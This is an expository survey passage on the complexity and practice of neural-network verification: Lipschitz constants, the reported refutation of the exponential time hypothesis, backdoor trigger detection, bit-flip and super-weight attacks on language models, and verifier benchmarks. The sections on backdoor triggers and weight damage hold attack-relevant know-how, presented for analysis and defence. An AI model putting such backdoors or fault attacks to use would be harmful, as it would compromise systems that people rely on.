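Restricting a network's weights can make some questions about it easy to answer. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the function is convex, meaning its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses in optimal control and optimal transport. Finding the smallest output of such a network takes polynomial time, so it is easy to check whether the output ever falls below a limit.

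Checking that the output never rises above a limit remains hard. Soltanalian describes a network with two ReLUs for each edge of a graph, which together compute |xi − xj| for the two nodes that the edge joins. All the output weights are positive, so the network is input-convex. Its largest output on the unit box equals the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when we split the nodes, and finding this number is NP-hard.

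The difficulty of computing the Lipschitz constant L depends on how distance is measured. For example, a network might add up units of the form max(0, w · x), where w is a list of weights. Its slopes on a region are the sum of the lists for the active units, and L is the size of the largest sum that any selection of lists can produce. If three units have the lists (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −4), selecting the first and third gives (4, −3), which is the largest sum under all three distances.

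| Distance between inputs | Size of (4, −3) | How to find the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4, the largest entry | For each input, add only the positive entries, then only the negative ones: 2d totals |
| l∞ | 7, the sum of the absolute entries | For each choice of signs, add the lists that help: 2^d totals |
| l2 | 5, the Euclidean length | No comparably short list of directions is known |

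The l1 case takes polynomial time. The l∞ case is NP-hard when the number of inputs d is unlimited, but fixed-parameter tractable in d because 2^d does not depend on the number of units. Froese and colleagues prove that both methods extend to deeper input-convex networks if linear programs replace the simple sums.

In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved that, for the l2 distance, deciding whether L reaches a given value is NP-complete, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Das and colleagues proved W[1]-hardness for every l_p distance with rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. They also list three other independent proofs for the l2 case, including one found by an AI pipeline.

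A convex function cannot rise and then fall, so this construction cannot use the spikes from the clique network. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana instead choose weight lists that form the edges of a polygon inside a circle. The sums reach the circle only at the polygon's corners, and each corner represents one choice. Additional coordinates hold labels, and their sum reaches the greatest possible length only if the choices agree.

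Approximation helps more here than it does for general networks. Froese and colleagues cite a sampling method whose running time, for d inputs and a relative error of ε, is (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial. With five inputs, the first factor is about 4 million for an error of 10% and 3 × 10^11 for 1%. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, unless FPT = W[1], deterministic methods cannot avoid some such growth, since none runs in g(d) times a polynomial in the instance's length and 1/ε for any computable function g. Rough estimates are therefore feasible with few inputs, but very precise ones may not be.

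### What the exponential time hypothesis supported

Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, they showed that, for any fixed number of layers, no method runs in f(d) · N^o(d) steps, where o(d) grows more slowly than d. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it soon after the extended version of Froese and colleagues' paper appeared in September 2026.

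According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves satisfiability for clauses of any fixed length in a number of steps that is polynomial apart from the factor

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The ratio of √(log n) to log log n grows without bound, though very slowly, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. At a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, √(log n) is about 4.5 and log log n is about 4.3, so the exponent is still close to n even if the constant hidden in the O is 1.

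A computer has checked a version of the proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Simpler proofs followed within days. By late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The refutation affects only the results that assumed the hypothesis.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method decides whether a violation exists | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
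| No polynomial-time method approximates the distance well | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No method runs in f(d) · N^c steps | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| Going through all regions is essentially optimal | Exponential time hypothesis | No longer supported |
| Approximating the distance takes close to 2^(n^c) steps, for some c | Exponential time hypothesis | No longer supported as stated |

The exponential time hypothesis ruled out a method that takes N^√d steps, which for 100 inputs would reduce the exponent from 100 to 10. W[1]-hardness does not rule it out, because the method's exponent still grows with d. Researchers now have no proof, even a conditional one of this kind, that such a method cannot exist.

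Computational Complexity points out that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. The hardness proofs translate satisfiability into cliques and cliques into networks, so a faster method for satisfiability does not automatically give a faster one for networks. Translating in the opposite direction can add so many variables that the speedup is lost. For this reason, the new satisfiability algorithm brings no improvement for problems such as the travelling salesman.

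The exponential time hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for that assumption. The refutation doesn't show that FPT = W[1], because FPT ≠ W[1] could still hold even though the hypothesis is false.

The last result in the table, by Weng and colleagues, can be recovered under a weaker assumption. Their translation increases the size of an instance only polynomially, so it would be enough to assume that 3-SAT needs 2^(n^a) steps for some a above zero, though the constant c might be smaller. The new algorithm is far from refuting this assumption.

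In practice, nothing has changed for verifiers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings of OpenAI's algorithm that even the better of its two versions tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Szeider's figure doesn't apply to the later algorithms, but the first of those were designed to be simple to understand rather than fast.

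### Random noise in the weights

Some problems are hard only on instances that depend on delicate coincidences. For example, the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice but takes exponential time on specially built instances. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst possible instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and we average the running time over the noise. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial whatever instance the adversary chooses.

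Soltanalian proved that exact verification does not pass this test, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time method can solve with at most a 1/3 chance of error on every instance. If exact verification did pass, the hard networks would be isolated points among easy ones. The assumption about BPP implies P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect it.

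In his model, the original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. Each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The results are then rounded to a fine grid and kept between −2 and 2. Under the assumption, no verifier that always answers correctly has a polynomial average running time for every original network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which no unit has more than three inputs.

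An ordinary formula network would not be enough to prove this. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and only 1/3 less if the best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied. The noise affects up to 14 numbers per clause, so its combined effect on a long formula could easily exceed 1/3.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Håstad. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, even if we know that the formula is one or the other. The largest output is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10. A threshold of 19m/60, halfway between them, leaves a margin of at least m/60 on each side, which grows with the size of the formula.

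The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it grows more slowly than the margin. Soltanalian bounds the change in output, at every input at once, by a weighted sum of the changes in the weights and biases, with coefficients that add up to at most 23m. The average size of each change is about 0.8 × 2^−11, so the bound is at most about 0.009m on average, compared with a margin of about 0.017m. Because the sum has many independent terms, it is rarely far from its average. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the formulas in the proof, which all have at least 64 clauses.

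A verifier that was fast on average would give a randomised method for satisfiability. We build the network, add the noise and run the verifier with a time limit of 100 times its average running time. The probability that the noise changes the answer is below 0.04%, the probability that the verifier runs out of time is at most 1%, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most 1%. The total probability of error is well below the 1/3 that BPP allows, so NP would be contained in BPP.

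A numerical experiment illustrates why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network built from eight clauses, and measured the noise level at which the bound failed in half of the trials. That level hardly changed when every copy came from an unsatisfiable formula (0.00115 for one copy and 0.00113 for 128), but it fell to 0.0000085 when only one copy did.

The bound is also conservative. In a separate test with the exact maxima, noise of 0.042 left the answer unchanged in 99.1% of trials with 128 copies, compared with 69.5% for a single copy. But noise of 0.063 shifted the maxima systematically in one direction, and adding copies no longer brought the success rate close to 100%.

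As already mentioned, Soltanalian states that the theorem is not about typical trained networks. He also states several other limits. The noise has a fixed size that does not depend on the size of the weight it changes, and it does not change the input box or the threshold. The theorem also does not rule out polynomial-time methods for networks with a fixed number of inputs, monotone networks, networks in which few units can switch within the input box, or networks whose training leaves wide margins.

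## Universal triggers, faulty weights and counting failures

Checking whether a network has a bad input requires one search, over inputs. Many other questions about fragility combine two searches, and their order matters. For example, "every input has some small change that alters its label" is a weaker statement than "one small change alters the label of every input". Wurm sorts such questions by the order of "there exists" and "for all", which explains most of the differences in how hard they are to answer. Questions about uncertain weights are the main exception.

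### One trigger for every input

A backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values. To detect one, we specify where the patch goes, a finite list of values each of its pixels can take, and a target label. We then ask whether some choice of patch values makes the network assign the target label to every allowed input.

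Wurm shows how hard this is with the earlier formula network, which outputs the number of true clauses at each corner. The patch covers some of the formula's variables. The network assigns the target label whenever at least one clause is false, so a trigger works if no setting of the remaining variables makes every clause true.

Suppose the patch sets u, the rest of the input is v, and the formula is (u or v) and (u or not v). With u = 0, no value of v makes both clauses true, so u = 0 is a trigger. If the formula is instead (u or v) and (not u or v), no trigger exists, because v = 1 makes the formula true for either value of u, even though both patch values give the target label when v = 0.

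Checking a proposed trigger means proving something about every input, which is itself coNP-complete, so a trigger is not evidence for a "yes" answer that can be checked quickly. Trigger detection belongs to a larger class called Σ2P, whose problems have yes-answers with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP questions. Wurm proves that trigger detection is complete for Σ2P, so it is among the hardest problems in the class.

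Σ2P is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP make up the first level, and each further level allows one more switch between "there exists" and "for all".

### Why robustness checks are not enough

A perfect robustness verifier could test any single trigger in one call, but there are too many triggers to test one by one. A patch of nine pixels with 256 possible values each allows about 5 × 10^21 triggers. Another method might need only a few well-chosen calls.

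The problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with such calls form the class Δ2P, which lies inside Σ2P. If trigger detection were in Δ2P, every problem in Σ2P would be too, because they all reduce to trigger detection. All higher levels of the hierarchy would then also equal Δ2P. Most theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse in this way, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Wurm's statement that backdoor detection is "provably harder than robustness certification" depends on this assumption.

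A small patch can be checked by trying every setting. Nine black-or-white pixels have only 512 settings, so 512 calls are enough. The definition is also strict, since a patch that fails on even one input doesn't count as a trigger, while an attacker might be happy with one that works 99% of the time. Finding that a trigger exists doesn't prove that anybody planted it. Cryptographically planted backdoors need a separate argument, because the claim about them concerns particular constructions, not the worst case.

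Some detection tools let the patch values vary continuously so that they can use gradient search. Wurm shows that this can produce false alarms. The formula (u or not u or u) is true for both u = 0 and u = 1, so the network built from it has no trigger with those values. But at u = 1/2, the network treats both u and "not u" as false and assigns the target label. Wurm suggests that this may be why real tools reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. That is plausible, but the evidence is a one-clause formula, not a trained network. Whether trigger detection with continuous values is Σ2P-hard remains open.

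The table shows part of Wurm's classification for ReLU networks. Π2P, the counterpart of Σ2P, starts with "for all". The classes in the last two rows are explained below.

| Question | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input violate the requirement? | exists input | NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when a given input rises? | for all pairs of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does one trigger from a finite list work on every input? | exists trigger, for all inputs | Σ2P-complete |
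| Does every input have a small change that alters its label? | for all inputs, exists change | in Π2P, hardness open |
| Can changing at most k weights, to values on a grid, make every input safe? | exists weights, for all inputs | in Σ2P, hardness open |
| Can some weights within their tolerances cause a violation? | exists weights, exists input | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Is the network safe for all weights within their tolerances? | for all weights, for all inputs | ∀ℝ-complete |

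### Uncertain weights

The last two questions are hard because they involve multiplying unknowns, even though they never switch between "there exists" and "for all". In a chain of two identity units, which pass on their sums unchanged, the output is w2 · w1 · x. This is linear in x if the weights are known, but if they are also unknown, it is a product of three unknowns.

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this problem, and ∀ℝ contains the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger than NP.

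Wurm proves that finding a violation under weight uncertainty is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks of identity units. With fixed weights, linear programming answers the usual verification questions about such networks in polynomial time. The proof turns equations into networks. Take the equations a + a = b and a · b = 1, with both unknowns between 1/2 and 2:

1. The network's only input is fixed at 1. Multiplying it by uncertain weights a and b gives two units with the values a and b.
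2. A third uncertain weight, q, appears in two places. It multiplies the input to give q, and it multiplies the unit with value a to give q · a.
3. The output counts as a violation if q = b, q · a = 1 and a + a = b.

A violation therefore exists exactly when the equations have a solution. Here the solution is a = 1/√2 and b = √2. Neither has a finite decimal expansion, so nobody could write out these weights in full as evidence. Guessing which units are active made ordinary verification an NP problem, but it doesn't help here because the remaining equations still contain products.

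The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when every tolerance is tightened below 1/P^c, where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant. However, the proof shares some weights between two places, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open what happens if no weight is shared, or if only one weight is faulty. The proof also expresses the violation as exact equations, so it doesn't show that the problem is equally hard if violations must exceed some margin.

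Digital chips store each weight in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem easier in theory. Evidence for a violation can then list the faulty weights and the active units, and linear programming can check whether some input causes the violation, so the problem is back in NP. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million possible single-bit faults, each of which gives an ordinary verification problem. Huang (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, analyses the network with symbols in place of the weights that might change, which avoids starting with a separate check for each fault. The tool, BFAVerifier, either proves that no successful bit-flip attack exists or identifies all the vulnerable weights.

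### Damaging weights that are easy to find

People often quickly find weights whose removal badly damages a large trained model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of the language model Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%, and its text became gibberish. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. They found the critical weight by running the model once and looking for extreme internal signals.

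In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) severely damaged image classifiers and language models by reversing the signs of one or two weights, although reversing the signs of 100,000 randomly chosen weights often had little effect. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one bit can bring a language model's accuracy close to zero, and that such bits occur in many layers.

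These results do not contradict Wurm's theorem, which is about the worst case. The searches also need to find only one weight that does obvious harm, and running the damaged model is enough to confirm that harm. They don't have to find every dangerous combination of small errors or prove that none exists.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed weights chosen for their size and saw no measurable effect. This second result is harder to interpret, because those models might have no critical weights or the method might have missed them.

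Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took the top 64 bits proposed by each of five heuristics and flipped them one at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the bits from four of the heuristics reduced accuracy by even a tenth, but five bits from the other heuristic did. A tester who had used only those four heuristics could easily have concluded that no single bit in the model mattered much. In Mistral-7B, the number of bits that at least halved accuracy ranged from 1 to 62, depending on the heuristic.

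### Counting violating inputs

A single witness from a verifier doesn't show whether the network fails on one input or on a tenth of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies counting all the violating inputs. It restricts inputs to a grid so that the count is finite. In the two-unit network from the first section, violations fill 5% of the range from 0 to 4. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 401 points, of which 19 are violations, or 4.7%. With steps of 0.1, only one of the 41 points is a violation, or 2.4%.

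The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Its standard complete problem is counting the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs is also #P-complete. They rely on the translation by Katz and colleagues, whose repaired version matches each satisfying assignment with exactly one violating input. NP-completeness alone would not be enough for the proof, because a translation can preserve yes-or-no answers without preserving counts.

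An exact counter would be more powerful than a robustness verifier. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including trigger detection.

Marzari and colleagues count violating inputs by asking a verifier whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If both answers are yes, they cut the box in half and repeat the check on each half. If only one answer is yes, the whole box is either safe or unsafe, and they can count its points directly.

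For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it reached the 24-hour limit. One reason is that the method has to keep dividing the input space wherever safe and unsafe inputs meet. With 100 grid steps per input, a diagonal boundary crosses roughly 100 cells in two dimensions but 100 million in five. Other exact methods might be faster.

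Their approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the box in two and keeps one part at random. Each violating input survives s cuts with probability 2^−s, so multiplying the number of survivors by 2^s gives the right total on average. Dividing this estimate by 2^β, for a small β, limits the chance of overestimating to at most 2^−β. The method repeats the process t times and uses the lowest estimate as a lower limit on the violations, which is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is below 1%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the violations. Badly placed cuts loosen both limits but don't weaken these guarantees on the chance of error.

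They applied CountingProVe to the aircraft collision networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. For one network and one safety requirement, it put the share of violating inputs between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours, while the exact method timed out. That share equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely, which may not be true in real flights.

### Training a robust network

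Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU classifier robust at even one given input is Σ2P-complete. This result concerns training a robust network, which is a different problem from finding the weak points of a finished one. The question is whether weights exist that give all nearby inputs the same label, which has the same form as trigger detection, with weights in place of the trigger. In the proof, some of a formula's variables become weights and the others become inputs. The allowed weights must be restricted, because setting them all to zero would give every input the same label.

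Attacking a fixed classifier is only NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi argue that this difference helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They also describe a defence that reverses the difference. It attacks each input as it arrives to measure how robust the classifier is there. Running this defence is NP-hard, but fooling it is Σ2P-hard, because the attacker needs a mislabelled input with no differently labelled input nearby. Both comparisons are about solving the hardest instances exactly, whereas real attackers and trainers settle for approximate solutions, so the explanation is suggestive but not established.

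In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) study learning from random examples rather than analyzing worst-case weights. They construct two tasks in which a simple linear rule classifies well and a robust classifier exists. A learner with unlimited time could find the robust classifier from relatively few examples, but no efficient learner of the kinds they consider can.

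For one task, the result covers statistical-query learners, which use only averages over the data. According to an earlier version of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), these include most known learning algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent, but not nearest-neighbour methods. Such a learner needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier, because the two labels differ clearly only along a few hidden directions, and even there many of their averages match. For the other task, the result covers every efficient learner but relies on a cryptographic assumption. The two tasks show that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning, but they don't show that this is true of recognising photographs.

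Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, find a different obstacle, the size of the network. In one version of their construction, the examples have first coordinates 0.67, 0.4, 0.29, 0.22 and so on, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The second coordinate is a tiny δ when the label is 1 and zero otherwise. A small network can label every example correctly using only the second coordinate, but erasing δ makes it fail. Without δ, the network has to switch its output between each pair of neighbouring examples. A network of fixed size can do this only a limited number of times, but a larger one can be both accurate and stable.

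The paper concludes that training with any fixed architecture gives networks that are inaccurate or unstable on such problems. But the theorem requires a number of examples that grows as the product of the layer widths, raised to the power 3/2. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, that is about 10^45 examples, apart from a constant factor, so the theorem has little bearing on deep networks trained on realistic amounts of data.

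Bastounis and colleagues also prove that for some training sets, no algorithm can compute the outputs of a nearly optimal network with a probability above 1/2, even though such a network exists. The result holds however long the algorithm runs, and it assumes that the algorithm can read the training inputs to any accuracy it chooses, but never exactly.

A network can be hard to make robust even when its fragile inputs are easy to find. In the construction with the tiny second coordinate, an attacker only has to erase δ. The simple linear rule in Bubeck and colleagues' tasks is just as easy to attack, because an attacker can read directly from its weights which way to move an input.

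## Exhaustive search and proofs of safety

The most direct way to prove that a set contains no fragile input is to try every input in it, but even tiny changes to an image produce too many inputs to try. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. Nobody could see the difference if each pixel moved up or down by at most one grey level, yet these changes produce 3^784 images, or about 10^374.

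The search through every linear region that Froese and colleagues describe is practical only with very few inputs. With ten inputs, 100 units can create 2 × 10^13 regions, and a computer solving a million linear programs per second would need more than seven months to go through them. With 784 inputs, the same units can create 2^100 regions, one for each on/off pattern.

Complete verifiers therefore try to check many regions with one calculation. They compute a limit that the output cannot exceed anywhere in a set of inputs. If the limit satisfies the requirement, the whole set is safe. If it doesn't, they split the set and compute a tighter limit for each piece.

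### Interval bounds

The way to get such a limit with the least computation is to track a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time. For example, let x range from 0 to 1.8 in the two-unit network from the first section, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2). Then x − 1 lies between −1 and 0.8, so the first unit outputs at most 0.8. Since x − 2 lies between −2 and −0.2, the second unit is always off. The output therefore never exceeds 0.8, which proves in a single pass that the network stays below 0.9 on this range.

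When x ranges from 0 to 4, the same method gives a limit of 3, although the true maximum is 1. The first unit reaches its largest value, 3, at x = 4, but the second unit is off only when x is at most 2. Interval arithmetic combines the first unit's 3 with the second unit's 0, even though no single input produces both.

The computed range can be wider than the true range but always contains it. A proof of safety based on the computed range is therefore correct, but if the proof fails, the network may still be safe.

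### Replacing a ReLU with a triangle

Linear constraints can keep some of the connection between units that intervals lose. Suppose the sum x that enters a ReLU can range from l to u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The graph of z = max(0, x) has a bend, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

A verifier that uses the triangle allows every point inside it, including points the real unit never produces. Replacing an exact shape with a larger, simpler one is called a relaxation. A unit whose sum cannot change sign on the set needs no relaxation, because it is linear there.

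A very small network shows what the relaxation loses:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1

The output y is always 0 because it is the difference between two identical units. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so it allows y to be anything from −1 to 1. The triangle relaxation is tighter. Its upper edge is z ≤ (x + 1)/2, so at x = 0 each unit can take any value from 0 to 1/2. The largest y a linear program finds is therefore 1/2, with one unit at 1/2 and the other at 0. This bound proves that y < 0.6 but not that y < 0.4, although both are true. A program could detect that these two units are identical and cancel them, but trained networks contain many units that are only similar and don't cancel exactly.

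Solving a linear program for every unit of a large network is slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen verifiers, and the strongest, α,β-CROWN, mostly uses a faster method. This method bounds each ReLU with one straight line above and one below, then combines the lines of successive layers to get a linear bound on the output. This mainly requires matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly.

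The line below a ReLU can be z ≥ αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the small network, applying it to the subtracted unit gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side reaches 1 between x = −1 and x = 1. If α is 1/2, it equals 1/2 everywhere. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final limit, so here it can match the linear program without solving one. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT instead enclose the values in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with parallel opposite sides. A standard zonotope also gives 1/2 here.

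### Exact encodings and splitting

To get the exact maximum, a verifier has to take account of which units are on. A mixed-integer program does this by giving each unit an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u · a, z ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ x, so z equals x. If a = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z equals 0. In the small network, both units must output x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the program finds the true maximum of 0.

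If we let a take fractional values, these constraints allow exactly the triangle. A solver usually starts from this easier version and then fixes the variables one at a time. Tight bounds l and u help by shrinking the triangles and showing that some units never switch. If only k units can switch within the set, there are at most 2^k cases to consider, however many units the network has.

Most leading verifiers organise this work themselves, with a method called branch and bound:

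1. Compute a limit on the output for the current set. If it satisfies the requirement, the set is safe.
2. Otherwise, look for a witness in the set, usually with gradient search. If one turns up, stop.
3. If neither step gives an answer, split the set and start again on each part. The verifier either cuts the range of an input in two or assumes that a unit is on in one part and off in the other.

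In the small network, one split at x = 0 is enough. For x from 0 to 1, both units output x, and for x from −1 to 0, both output 0. The relaxations are exact on each side, so the limit drops from 1/2 to 0.

The procedure always ends for a ReLU network if the arithmetic is exact and the verifier splits on units, although it may have to check all 2^k on/off patterns of the k units that can switch. It saves work when a proof succeeds early. If 300 units can switch and the limit is good enough to prove safety after the verifier has fixed 10 of them, that one calculation covers 2^290 patterns.

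PyRAT divides the input ranges on small problems and splits on whether units are on or off in larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT uses a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When it rules out a combination of on/off states, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

### Why the limits get worse with depth

The triangle is tallest at x = 0, where its height is u · |l|/(u − l). This height is 1/2 if x ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 if x ranges from −2 to 2. A loose limit in one layer therefore widens the triangles in the next.

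Suppose we chain copies of the small network, multiplying each copy's output y by 4 before passing it to the next. Every copy outputs 0, but the relaxation allows the first output to lie anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2, so the second copy's input appears to range from −2 to 2 and its output from −1 to 1. The error doubles with every copy and reaches 256 after ten. Splitting the original input at x = 0 removes the error entirely, because the relaxation then gives exactly 0 for the first copy's output. The order in which a verifier splits can therefore matter a great deal.

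In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much of the problem came from shortcuts in the fast verifiers. They showed that one framework covered every verifier they knew of based on relaxed linear programs. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best answers this framework allows.

Gradient search gives an upper bound on the smallest change that causes an error, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Salman and colleagues found that even the best relaxation narrowed this gap only slightly on standard image collections, whether the networks were trained normally or for robustness. Better algorithms for the same relaxation would therefore not have helped much.

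The barrier is an experimental finding about methods that relax one unit at a time. It doesn't apply to splitting, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of single units. Consider max(0, x1 + x2), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. The triangle relaxation uses only the sum, which ranges from −2 to 2, so it allows an output of up to 1 whenever the sum is 0. The sum is 0 at the corner (1, −1), where the unit outputs 0. A relaxation that treats the two inputs separately can require an output of exactly 0 there.

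With these tighter constraints, a fast verifier outperformed the strongest possible method restricted by the barrier. The constraints don't help with y = max(0, x) − max(0, x), because each unit has only one input and the triangle is already the best shape. A relaxation of both units together would include the constraint that their outputs are equal, which gives the correct answer, y = 0. Such relaxations take more computation as they cover more units.

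### What verifiers can solve in 2026

The annual verification competition gives each tool a network, a requirement and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on 16 main groups of problems. The 2026 competition had 24 main groups, with 3,373 problems in total. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million weights and biases, and the average time limit in each group ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

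α,β-CROWN came first in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the main problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 witnesses. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 92%. Two researchers had created it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

| Networks | Weights and biases | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
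| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Random logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
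| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

Image classifiers account for 200 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled 15 of its 18 problems in under 30 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each. Some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's units may never switch.

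The 94% is not the success rate on typical networks, because sentence classifiers supply almost a third of the problems and the CIFAR-100 problems exclude images that a basic verifier could handle. A separate test of six image classifiers is more informative, because it used 10,000 test images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the 60,000 questions undecided overall, and 14% for the worst network. Ladner and colleagues selected 60 of these questions for the competition, which allowed less time, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

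Even these six networks are not typical, because they were trained to make their robustness easy to prove. The network with the most undecided cases labels 85% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and robust for only 60% of the images.

#### Witnesses are easier to get than proofs

Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It tries gradient search, then computes linear bounds without splitting, and stops if neither works. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 counterexamples that the best tools found, but only 161 of the 418 proofs. On the aircraft networks, it found 38 of 47 counterexamples and 54 of 139 proofs. In these cases, splitting helps mostly with finding proofs.

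The 100 networks built from logical formulas show the same imbalance. Their construction is like that of Katz and colleagues, and the formulas have 2 to 100 variables. Three tools, NNV, n2v and ACT, found witnesses for all 50 satisfiable formulas, but proved safety for at most one of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. Four other tools solved all 100 problems. This is consistent with NP-completeness, because random formulas of this size are often easy for a good solver.

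Another group of networks contains violations planted to be hard for gradient search to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Gradient search succeeds on many ordinary problems, but a violation may still exist when it finds none, so it cannot replace a complete verifier.

How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch. For example, a unit that is always on, with a value z between 1 and 3, can be replaced with

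2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

The rewritten expression always equals z, but it contains two units whose state is uncertain. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the group, which includes the original networks, while SuperSimple solved 52. The rewriting doesn't change the fragile regions, so a timeout can reflect how a function is written.

### Transformers

Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but for attention a verifier has to bound products such as xy, where both x and y can vary.

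If x and y both range from −1 to 1, two flat planes lie above the product:

xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ −x + y + 1

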